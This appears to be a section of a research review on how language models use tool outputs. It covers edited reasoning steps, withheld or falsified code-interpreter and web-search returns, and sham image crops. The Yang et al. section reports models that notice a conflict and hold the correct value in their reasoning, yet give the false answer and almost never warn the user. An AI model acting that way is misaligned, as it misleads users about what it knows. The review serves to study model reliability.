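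### Wrong first steps: correlation and controlled edits

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a wrong first step lowers final accuracy by 40%, but that figure is a correlation. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively". They labelled the step wrong if the model gave a wrong answer when made to answer from that step alone. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, they kept the 38 problems that it solved in some traces but not in others. Traces with a wrong first step ended with a right answer 40% less often, and the correlation between a right first step and a right final answer was 0.60.

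The wrong first step may not have caused the wrong final answer, because a difficult problem makes both more likely. Liao and colleagues divided the problems into three groups by difficulty and still found a drop of 33% for the easiest group and 43% for the hardest. Difficulty also varies within each group, so it could still explain some of the drop.

In a controlled edit, they also took a correct solution that the model had written at the end of a trace, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They added "Alternatively" to both versions and let the model continue.

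| Model | Final accuracy, correct first step | Final accuracy, altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The two versions differ only in the altered number, so altering it caused the drops of 66 and 34 points. But the altered step was a polished, almost complete solution with a wrong result, and ordinary traces start very differently, so these drops do not measure how much harm a typical wrong first step does.

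The correct version also suggests that unnecessary reflection can introduce errors. When "Alternatively" prompted Qwen3-8B to continue after a correct solution, its final answer was wrong in 28.6% of attempts.

For a more realistic test, Liao and colleagues collected wrong first steps that the 7-billion-parameter model itself had written. They kept only the steps from which two small distilled models had failed to recover, leaving 53 competition problems. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower with the wrong first step than with the question alone. Qwen3-235B-A22B lost nothing and had the highest accuracy, at 47.2%. These losses are much smaller than 40%, partly because the problems were hard and the models had less accuracy to lose.

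*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that traces were less likely to end in a right answer when a larger share of their steps belonged to abandoned attempts. To test whether the abandoned attempts caused the errors, the researchers took 240 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and cut each one after an abandoned attempt. They generated eight continuations with the attempt left in, eight with it deleted, and eight with it replaced by a short summary. Deleting it improved accuracy. The researchers concluded that long failed attempts continue to bias a model even after it has backtracked. This limits what a corrective check can do, because the error it finds remains in the text the model reads.

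### Edits with a known right answer

When an experimenter changes one sentence in free-form reasoning, the answer the model should then give is often debatable. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into the answer. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the model marks six to eight rubric items as true or false, and a weighted sum gives the score. If the experimenter changes one item, the rule determines the new score. The other tasks were checking claims through yes-or-no questions, checking statements against a table, and predicting a program's output from a record of its steps.

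The tests covered 12 models and used two measures. The first is the share of items on which the model's answer followed from its own intermediate result. The second is the share on which the model's answer followed from its own result and, after that result was edited, from the edited one too. On average across models, the second share was lower by 18 percentage points for grading, 24 for claims, 24 for program output and 7 for tables. The models' answers therefore often agreed with their intermediate results without depending on them.

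The gap was widest where a model could reach an answer without using the intermediate result. Qwen3-235B's prediction of a program's output followed from its own record of the steps in 74% of cases, but from the edited record as well in only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger coding models work out the output directly from the program. Ignoring the edited record counts as a failure in this test, although a user would usually prefer an answer that does not depend on a corrupted record.

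Models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error into a correct intermediate result than when it corrected a wrong one. If checks behave in the same way, a mistaken check would change the answer more easily than a correct one. But Somov and colleagues could make corrections only on items where the model had already made a mistake. These items were probably harder for it, which may explain part of the difference. They also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

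In another experiment, the model passed the intermediate result to a tool instead of applying the rule itself, and the tool's output became the answer. This reduced the gap between the two measures to less than 3 points for most of the eight models tested.

Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule, but they attribute the gap on program output to models taking a shortcut. Because the tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from answering directly from the question, the experiment cannot show how much each problem contributed. It also tests only whether the model copies the edited result into the tool call, and never requires the model to judge whether the tool's output is correct.

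## Withholding or falsifying the output of a tool

When Somov and colleagues had a tool compute the final answer, the model only had to report the result. When a model instead uses code to check an answer it already has, the number the interpreter prints may disagree with that answer. Experimenters can measure how much the printed number affects the model's final answer by withholding it or replacing it with a false one.

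### Four versions of one call

The experimenter saves a trace up to the end of a tool call, including the code the model wrote. The model then continues from that point many times under each of four conditions:

1. True return: the interpreter's real output, which is 47 in the divisibility example.
2. No return: nothing, or a notice that the code could not run.
3. Sham return: output of the right form that has no bearing on the question, such as the time the program took. It serves as a placebo.
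4. Wrong return: a plausible false value.

The trace and the code are the same in all four conditions, so any difference between the answers comes from what the interpreter returns or from chance. In version A, where the model has already worked out 47, the experimenter can make the interpreter print 53. In version B, the model's own mistaken answer is 53, so printing 53 would not show whether the model had read the output, and the table uses 46 instead.

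| First answer | True return | No return | Sham return | Wrong return | What the pattern means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (A) | 47 | 47 | 47 | 53 | The model uses the return, but did not need it here |
| 47 (A) | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | The model rejected the false value or paid no attention to it |
| 47 (A) | 47 | 53 | 53 | 53 | The true return preserved a right answer that the model would have abandoned |
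| 53 (B) | 47 | 53 | 53 | 46 | The model uses the return, and the true one corrected an error |
| 53 (B) | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | The model found the overlap without the return, perhaps while writing the loop |
| 53 (B) | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | The model ignored a correct return |

If the model in version A changes its answer to 53, that does not show that the check is useful, because a model that copied whatever the interpreter printed would do the same.

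A model that still answers 47 is also hard to interpret. It may have rechecked 33 + 20 − 6 and concluded that the loop had a bug, which would be sound judgment. Or it may have written "the code confirms 47" without registering the number the tool returned. Version B helps to separate these explanations, because a model that ignores the tool's output will also keep its answer of 53 when the interpreter correctly prints 47. A model with good judgment will correct its answer in that case, but keep a correct answer when the tool's output is false.

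The experimenter must also decide how long the fault lasts. If only one call returns a false value, a model that reruns its code gets the correct one. If every call returns a false value, rerunning the code seems to confirm the error.

Few published experiments include all four conditions. Most compare true and false tool outputs in separate runs that start from the question, so the traces may differ before the call as well as after it. One exception is *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), which keeps the trace and the call fixed but studies tools that return images.

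### False numbers from a code interpreter

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a code interpreter that printed false numbers. The task was 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers, with answers to three decimal places. After each successful run of the model's code, the experimenters replaced every number *o* in the output with

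s × o × r or s × o / r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p is a random number between 1 and 100, drawn so that half the values fall below 10, and s is either 1 or −1. The false number was therefore between half and twice the size of the true one, and had the wrong sign on half of the problems. With p = 12.8 and no change of sign, a printed 47 becomes about 53. The factor stayed the same throughout each problem, so running the same code again returned the same false number.

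The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false value ended up in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on problems that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows a selection of the models, and all figures are percentages. Yang and colleagues count a Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off as two models.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
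|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 65.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 87.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
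| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

On average, the models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool but adopted a false number on a third of the problems they could solve. GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B were about equally accurate without the tool, yet their override rates were 60.2% and 4.7%. Larger errors reduced adoption, but the average rate was still 24.5% when the false number was between 2 and 101 times too large or too small.

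How often the models adopted a false result depended heavily on the kind of problem. Where the false number kept the right sign, they adopted it in 20.5% of addition runs and 64.4% of multiplication runs. Gemini-3.7-flash never adopted a false sum, remainder or quotient, but it adopted 32% of the false powers. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 98.7% of the false logarithms. The models seem to reject false output mainly when they can easily work out the answer, or its rough size, themselves.

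The prompt told the models to use the interpreter, which makes their reliance on it more understandable. The experimenters also altered only numbers, so if a model had worked out its own answer and then written a program that compared it with the computed value and printed "True" or "False", the output would have been accurate. The falsification affected programs that printed the answer itself much more than programs that checked an answer the model already had.

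### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content without a tool call, either as information from the user or under a heading marked as context.

| Source of the false content | As a tool return | From the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summary by another model | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |

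For the code interpreter, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8% when the number came from the user. There is almost no such gap in the other two rows, so this does not show that models generally trust tools more than people. The conditions also differed in more than the number's stated source, including whether the model had a tool at all. A model given a sum and a suggested result may do the sum itself, while a model that has just sent the sum to an interpreter has less reason to.

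This finding agrees with *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which found that models rejected a wrong claim more often when it was labeled as coming from an outside source than when it appeared in their own reasoning. Output from code the model wrote itself may fall between these two cases, although neither experiment tests this.

Adoption rates can also vary between runs of the same test, which is a good reason not to treat any one rate as a fixed property of a model. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false claim that arrived as a tool result in 14 of 24 conversations on one day and in 7 of 24 four days later. The samples are small, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

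### Noticing the conflict and giving the false answer

The models often noticed that something was wrong. Yang and colleagues used another model to read the last stretch of reasoning in runs that ended with the false number. Qwen3-30B had mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of its 355 runs, and Qwen3-235B in 96.0% of its 173. The reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% of Qwen3-30B's runs and 64.2% of Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3-30B never warned the user, and Qwen3-235B did so in only 12 runs.

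The conflict figures are probably somewhat too high, because the label also covered remarks about rounding, formatting and failed code. The mentions of the correct value are firmer evidence. The GPT models showed conflicts far less often, in 4.1% and 13.8% of runs, but their developer provides only summaries of the reasoning, so the real rates could be higher.

Many checks in the Qwen traces detected an error. Judged by the final answer, those checks failed, because the model had the right number but did not use it.

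Nearly every model also called the interpreter more often when its output was false. Because the factor never changed, repeating the calculation would have produced the same false number, and a model that treated the agreement as confirmation would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% by telling the six models to verify conflicting returns with further tool calls, and accuracy with true returns stayed at about 99.9%. Telling the models to compare returns with their own knowledge reduced adoption to 31.2%, and telling them to report conflicts reduced it only to 38.6%. Further calls could not directly produce the right number, so at least some of the improvement from the verification prompt probably came from models relying on their own arithmetic.

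### False web-search results

Yang and colleagues altered web search results for 418 factual questions. The models answered 54.7% of the questions correctly without searching. When the altered results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one, the average adoption rate was 68.0% and the override rate was 56.4%. Adoption was 12.6% when the inserted answer was of the wrong kind, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor.

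A smaller test on 90 of the questions included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases, and in 33% to 40% of the cases where they had answered correctly without searching. The interpreter test did not include them.

This is harder to call overreliance than the same behavior in arithmetic, because a model cannot work out who is chancellor, its memory may be out of date, and deferring to a search result is usually right. But the override rate was also above one half for facts that never change, where outdated memory is not a reason to defer.

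Outcome-based reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce adoption in web search. Yang and colleagues trained three models with a reward for correct answers under both true and false search results. Adoption fell from 83.1% to 80.6% for Qwen3-30B, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Although the reward favored judging search results, the models did not learn to do so at this scale of training.

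### When a second call returns the truth

The interpreter stayed faulty throughout the arithmetic test, whereas Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, falsified at most one tool call per attempt. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems and told the models to use tools rather than calculate by hand. The table shows the share of correct final answers.

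| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True returns, no added check | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (31 of 31) |
| One false return, no added check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| One false return, compulsory review | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| One false return, optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| One false return, optional check by another method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

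In the compulsory review, the model submitted an answer, received a prompt to check its reasoning and tool use, and then submitted again. This review appears to have corrected every error, whereas a forced review in *MatSciBench* lowered accuracy. An obvious difference is that the Claude models could consult a tool that now worked properly.

Across both models, 11 of the 55 reviewed attempts repeated the identical call, 39 made a different call, and 5 made no further call. The repeated calls now returned the true value, so some of the recovery may come from trying again rather than from detecting the error. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi also point out that the problems were easy enough to solve mentally. Most conditions had fewer than 30 attempts, and the improvement was statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet.

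The optional checks had little effect because the models rarely requested them. The models called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 attempts and the other verification tool in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of the 26 attempts that used a check, but the models may have requested one mainly when the error was easy to see.

In a separate run described in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Claude Opus 5 made much more use of an independent check. It called a reliable verification tool in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time. The prompt also invited the model to verify, so the result does not show what the tool alone contributed.

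### Paired runs over the same data

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks on small tables. An agent attempts each task once with true tool output and once with output that a hidden program has altered, while the underlying table stays the same. In one task, the agent must find the store with the highest revenue. The true output is Store B with $450,000, and the altered output is Store A with the same amount. The agent would not find this error by checking whether the amount looks reasonable, but could find it by reading the rows of the table.

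In three agent frameworks running a GPT model on 118 tasks, falsified tool output reduced the success rate from 99% to 67%, 98% to 59% and 92% to 66%. These figures understate the effect of receiving false output, because the agent never received any in 14% to 26% of the altered runs. In smaller tests with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, success on numerical tasks also fell for every combination of model and framework.

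Tao and Yin then separated checking from retrying by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks with only the first relevant output falsified.

| Procedure | Success with false output |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| Second attempt receives the first answer and verifies it | 90% |
| Both attempts also receive a checklist of likely errors | 97% |

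The second attempt in the plain retry did not see the first answer and was not told to verify anything. It succeeded because the tools were now returning true output. Seeing the first answer may have made the verifying agent more likely to accept it, but part of the gap may come from scoring. Human graders rated the verifying agent right on all 20 tasks in a sample, while the automatic scorer had given it 80%.

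In a further experiment, Tao and Yin changed the evidence available at the second stage. They used 24 tasks and made two second-stage attempts at each. The review started from a saved transcript in which the agent had already received false evidence, while the retry started afresh. With true evidence at the second stage, 48 of 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews ended in the right answer. With false evidence, no retry or review did. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the second-stage evidence was true, even when the agent had earlier received false evidence.

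Agents also adopted false conclusions after checking them. When the hidden program could falsify later outputs as well as the first, Tao and Yin found 101 such cases in 1,572 runs. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned false output. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered check, but the scorer could automatically confirm that this check contained the right answer in only one case. These cases are mostly evidence of unreliable checks rather than of agents ignoring good ones.

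### Correct output that the model ignores

Models trained to solve mathematics problems with code also make the opposite error, ignoring correct tool output. Xu, Ji and colleagues studied models that had learned to use a Python interpreter through reinforcement learning, including versions of ReTool, in *When to Trust Tools?* (2026). In one trace, the task was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The model's own reasoning gave 18, the interpreter returned the correct value of 17, and the model answered 18.

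Models sometimes leave a tool's correction unused. Xu and colleagues had a language model examine more than 32,000 traces. Between 40% and 60% of the traces with wrong answers contained a conflict between the tested model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the tested model followed its own reasoning. In every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model ignored correct tool output.

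These figures come from reading finished traces, so they do not show that the model would have answered correctly if it had attended more closely to the output. The 15% is also a share of errors, so it excludes cases where a model rejects a false output and answers correctly. It therefore cannot show whether these models would do better if they trusted the interpreter more often.

Xu and colleagues measured a model's confidence while writing code as the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each position. If the score was at least 0.96, they inserted a sentence after the tool return telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, they inserted one telling it to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. Average accuracy over five problem sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. For the 32-billion-parameter ReTool model, it rose from 61.7%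 to 69.2%.

Accuracy fell when the threshold was set so low that the model was always told to trust the output. The models therefore gained from a better rule for when to believe the interpreter, not from believing it more in general. But both inserted sentences could also have changed how long the model kept reasoning, and Xu and colleagues report no test with a neutral sentence in the same place.

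This result is compatible with the arithmetic test, in which models adopted false output too readily, because the two studies measure different things. Yang and colleagues report how often general-purpose models passed on a false number, while Xu and colleagues report how often the errors of specially trained models involved a true number. The same model could accept false output and reject true output, and a model that trusted tools half the time regardless of their accuracy would do both.

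Li and colleagues discouraged recalculation by hand when training *CoRT*. Recalculating wastes tokens when the interpreter works, but it would have protected the models in the arithmetic test.

### Running code or only writing it

A model may benefit from writing a program even if the program never runs. Writing the loop in version B requires the model to state the condition "divisible by 3 or 5" precisely, which may be enough to reveal the overlap. An experimenter can test this by having the model write the program but not running it.

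*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests this kind of intervention on an artificial logic problem. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each a combination of yes-or-no variables. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of new data, and must identify the next term by subtracting the effect of every known term from every row. In the setting tested, a random guess is right 1 time in 220, or about 0.45%.

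The work grows with the number of known terms. With 127 known terms, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were each right in 3 of 100 attempts without tools. With code execution, Sol 5.6 was right in 50 of 50 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50.

Koplow and colleagues ran the execution test on two smaller models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They started from a step with 31 known terms that the model had solved by writing and running code. They kept the whole history, including the working program and its output, and told the model that it could no longer run code. The model then received data for the next step, made a prediction and could revise it up to three times.

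In 500 trials per model, the smaller model was right in 0.2% of its first predictions and none of its last revisions. The larger model was right in 0.4% of both. Both did no better than guessing, although they were highly accurate when they could run code. Having a working program, an example of its successful use and several chances to reconsider did not measurably help the models when they couldn't run the program.

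Koplow and colleagues also varied how many times a model could run code. With 127 known terms, one run was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model, while the 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and repairing its program. For the weaker model, the code's output therefore supplied the answer and also exposed faults in the program.

The result is clear for this task, but the models could not do the task at all by any other means. In the divisibility example, a model could probably work out what its loop would print, so removing execution might change very little. The test also differs from the no-return condition in the four-part design, where the model has just written the code for the current question. Here, the model had a program from the previous step and had to apply it by hand to new data. The models also had no answer of their own to check, since without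 execution they were guessing.

### Tools as sources and tools as checks

Most of the results so far concern tools that supply an answer rather than check one. In *When Tools Lie*, 213 of the 221 false returns came on the model's first tool call, usually at the start of the solution. Yang and colleagues did not require a model to reach its own answer before calling the interpreter, and their override rate comes from separate runs without the tool. The rate therefore shows that the model could have answered correctly, but not whether it had done so before it saw the false number. A model that had already written down its own answer might be harder to mislead, or easier if it had called the interpreter because it was unsure.

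No published experiment appears to falsify only the output of the calls a model chooses to make after it has a candidate answer. The second-stage test in ToxicBench comes close, but the experimenters imposed the review, and the evidence behind the first answer was false. The test shows that true evidence can correct a wrong answer, but not whether a false check would spoil a right one, as the printed 53 would in version A.

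*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) is a related study of program repair that includes a sham feedback condition. It used three small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and covered 290 combinations of model and programming task for which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each model then had four more attempts under several conditions. Success meant that at least one attempt passed both the visible tests and a hidden set. The counts for the failed program alone and for the sham feedback were calculated from the published differences.

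| What the model received | Problems solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The question only, for a fresh attempt | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and sham feedback in the same format | 11 |
| Its failed program and the real test results | 26 |

Real test results led to 15 more solutions than sham feedback, so the content of the feedback mattered, not just its presence. But the real results only brought the models back to the level of a fresh attempt, because seeing their own failed program had made them worse. This agrees with Mirzaei's finding that reviewing an answer rarely beats sampling new ones with the same compute.

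The advantage of real over sham feedback reversed in a small separate sample, and in later tests the two most informative kinds of feedback did no better than a placebo. Every program in the study had already failed, so the test could not measure whether feedback harms correct answers. The models were also far smaller than those people use as coding agents.

For larger agents, the evidence on checks after a first solution is observational. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The researchers used language models to mark the first point in each trace where the agent had a complete solution. They then reran the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and scored the result with the benchmark's official test.

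The agents went on to check their solution in 99.5% of cases. The checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those errors. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last, far more than the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues found in mathematics.

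Luo and colleagues did not alter the checks' output, so some of that rise may come from work that the checks did not prompt. Their procedure rebuilds the environment as it was when the agent had a complete solution. An experimenter could start from there, withhold or falsify the output of each later check, and measure how much of the 25.4 points remained.

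## Separating the effect of calling a tool from the effect of what it returns

Cutting a terminal agent's trace just before a check removes both the tool call and its output, so either could explain a change in the final answer. The call alone can change the answer, since writing the loop in version B of the divisibility example may be enough to reveal the overlap. Receiving output of any kind may also make a model more confident in the answer it already had.

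Comparing a tool's true output with a sham output after the same call separates the effect of the output from the effect of the call, but a convincing sham is hard to design for code. If a program should print a count and the model instead receives the program's running time, the model can detect that something is wrong. A sham is easier to make for an image-cropping tool, which can return a different part of the same image. The most detailed measurements therefore come from models that crop and enlarge images.

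### Three paths from the question to the answer

These models receive a photograph and a question about it, such as what material a person's glove is made of. If the glove is too small to make out, the model can write the coordinates of a rectangle around it. Software crops the image to that rectangle, enlarges the crop and inserts it into the trace, and the model continues from there.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues draw this process as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The image and the question lead to the answer along three paths:

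- The direct path runs straight from the image and question to the answer. The model sees the whole photograph from the start and may not need a crop.
- The evidence path runs from the call to the returned crop, and from the crop to the answer.
- The shortcut runs from the call to the answer without passing through the crop. A model that writes "let's zoom in to confirm it is rubber" may become surer of rubber whatever the crop shows.

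With several calls, each new call also depends on all the earlier calls and crops.

In one printed trace, the model DeepEyes seems to take the shortcut. It wrote that the glove was probably rubber and asked to zoom in to confirm this. The experimenters returned an image of random noise. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and correctly answered rubber.

Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels. They switched the tool on or off, corrupted every crop in a trace, and replaced a single crop while keeping everything before it fixed.

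### Switching the tool off and corrupting every crop

They switched the tool off by replacing the model's instructions with a request to reason step by step and answer. They corrupted the crops by returning a rectangle of the requested shape from a random place in the same photograph. The table shows results, in percentages, for six open models on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs.

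| Model | Accuracy, tool off | Accuracy, true crops | Accuracy, random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops | Accuracy, random crops and forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 | not tested |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 | 69.6 |
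| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 | 73.0 |

The tool raised accuracy by 5.5 points for Mini-o3 and 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but had no effect for DeepEyes. The effect also depended on the questions. The tool raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a harder set, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by 3.7 points on a set of everyday scenes.

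Random crops barely affected three of the models. DeepEyes gained 0.5 points, equivalent to one question, even though it cropped about once per question. Thyme, by contrast, made only about 0.1 calls per question, so there was almost nothing to corrupt.

For the other three models, accuracy fell sharply. Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points, but the crops cannot contribute that much to its accuracy, since it scored 82.3% with no tool. Much of the loss came from repeated calls. The models often detected that the returned image did not match their request and called the tool again. Mini-o3's average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and most of its runs reached the 12-call limit. Runs that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

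Wang and colleagues therefore added a forced-answer control. When a run reached the limit, they told the model that it could make no more calls and had to answer. This recovered 42.6 points of accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 13.0 for Mini-o3. Accuracy remained 16.8 to 51.2 points below accuracy with true crops, which they interpret as a sign that the models had lost useful evidence. Lost evidence can explain only part of this gap, because all three models also remained well below their accuracy with the tool off, by 11 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 46 for Mini-o3, so a long series of irrelevant crops seems to lower accuracy by itself.

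The score also depends on the kind of corruption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when every crop came back entirely black, twice its score with random crops. In one trace it apologized for a technical problem and answered from the original photograph. A black image is a poor sham because the model can recognize it as a fault, whereas a random crop looks like a normal tool result.

The simpler design, replaying the original trace with different images, would not work here because the model's later sentences describe what it saw in the true crops and would reveal the evidence the experimenter removed. The same problem arises when researchers edit a reasoning step but leave the text after it unchanged.

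### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing a single crop avoids both the leaked evidence and the repeated calls, because the measurement takes place immediately after the crop, before the model has written anything more. Wang and colleagues insert the marker that opens the model's answer and read the probabilities it gives to the four options, rescaled to add up to 1. They then calculate

lead = probability of the right option − probability of the strongest wrong option

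The lead runs from −1 to 1. They measure it before the call, after the call and its true crop, and after the same call and a sham crop, averaging over three random sham crops. The Visual Evidence Gain of a call is then

(lead after true crop − lead before call) − (lead after sham crop − lead before call)

Here are invented numbers for the question about the glove:

| Point in the trace | Rubber (right) | Leather (strongest wrong option) | Lead |
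|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| After the true crop | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| After the sham crop | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

The lead rises by 0.50 after the true crop and by 0.35 after the sham crop. The Visual Evidence Gain is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, so seven tenths of the apparent benefit would have occurred with a picture of something else. The lead before the call cancels out, so the gain is also the difference between the leads after the two crops, 0.80 − 0.65.

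The measure is negative when a true crop misleads the model, because the lead is measured for the right option. The True-Thinking Score for reasoning steps uses absolute values, so it cannot show when a step misleads the model.

The next table gives averages over all calls on V* for the three models that Wang and colleagues examined call by call.

| Model | Rise in lead, true crop | Rise in lead, sham crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with a gain near zero |
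|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

DeepEyes's lead rose twice as much after a tool call as any other model's, but 87% of that rise also occurred when the call returned an irrelevant crop. Without this control, comparing the lead before and after each call would have made DeepEyes look like the best user of the tool. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the irrelevant crop contributed nothing on average, and the whole rise came from the evidence.

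The shortcut may not account for all of the 0.359. The reading before the call forces the model to answer when it had decided to look first, so its lead there may be artificially low. Peng, Liu and colleagues mention this weakness in their own comparison of calling with answering immediately (*When Should a VLM Look?*, 2026). Visual Evidence Gain is not affected, because the reading before the call drops out of the formula.

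### When the model is already certain

A gain near zero can also mean that the model had little room to improve. If its lead is 0.98 before the call, even a perfect crop can add only 0.02. Wang and colleagues call a model saturated when its lead exceeds 0.95. DeepEyes was saturated before 37% of its calls, Mini-o3 before 21% and Qwen3-VL-8B before 64%.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, saturated calls had a gain of about zero and other calls averaged 0.55, so the overall average of 0.198 combines very useful calls with redundant ones. For DeepEyes, unsaturated calls still averaged only 0.10, so certainty does not explain why its crops mattered so little.

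A call by a saturated model resembles the check in version A, where the answer was already right. Visual Evidence Gain cannot show whether such a model would change its answer if a crop contradicted it, because a random piece of the photograph usually doesn't contradict the answer. Testing that requires the tool to return something plausible but false, like the false numbers in the code interpreter experiments.

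Calls also became less useful later in a trace. Mini-o3's average gain fell from 0.104 on its first call to 0.070 on the second, 0.032 on the third and 0.011 from the fourth onwards. Over the same range, the share of calls in which the true crop produced a lead more than 0.05 lower than the sham did rose from 11% to 21%.

An earlier call may have little immediate effect but make a later call possible. If a crop shows that the glove is not in the left half of the photograph, the model may be no surer of the material but will know to look on the right. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026), on medical images, raises this point and proposes a separate score for how the result of a call changes the model's choice of the next region to inspect. Visual Evidence Gain does not measure this benefit.

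### Sorting whole traces

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort each trace into one of four groups:

1. No call: the model never used the tool.
2. Calling without looking: the lead was already above 0.95 before the first call, or no call in the trace had a gain of at least 0.01.
3. Looking without planning: some crop helped, but the model kept calling after its lead had passed 0.95, or it reached the call limit.
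4. Calibrated: every other trace.

They then divided the accuracy gain from the tool among the groups:

total gain = sum over groups of (share of traces × average gain within the group)

For Qwen3-VL-8B, 20.9% of traces were calibrated. On those questions, the model was 36.2 points more accurate with the tool than without it, so the group contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share of traces on V*, with its contribution in points in brackets.

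| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
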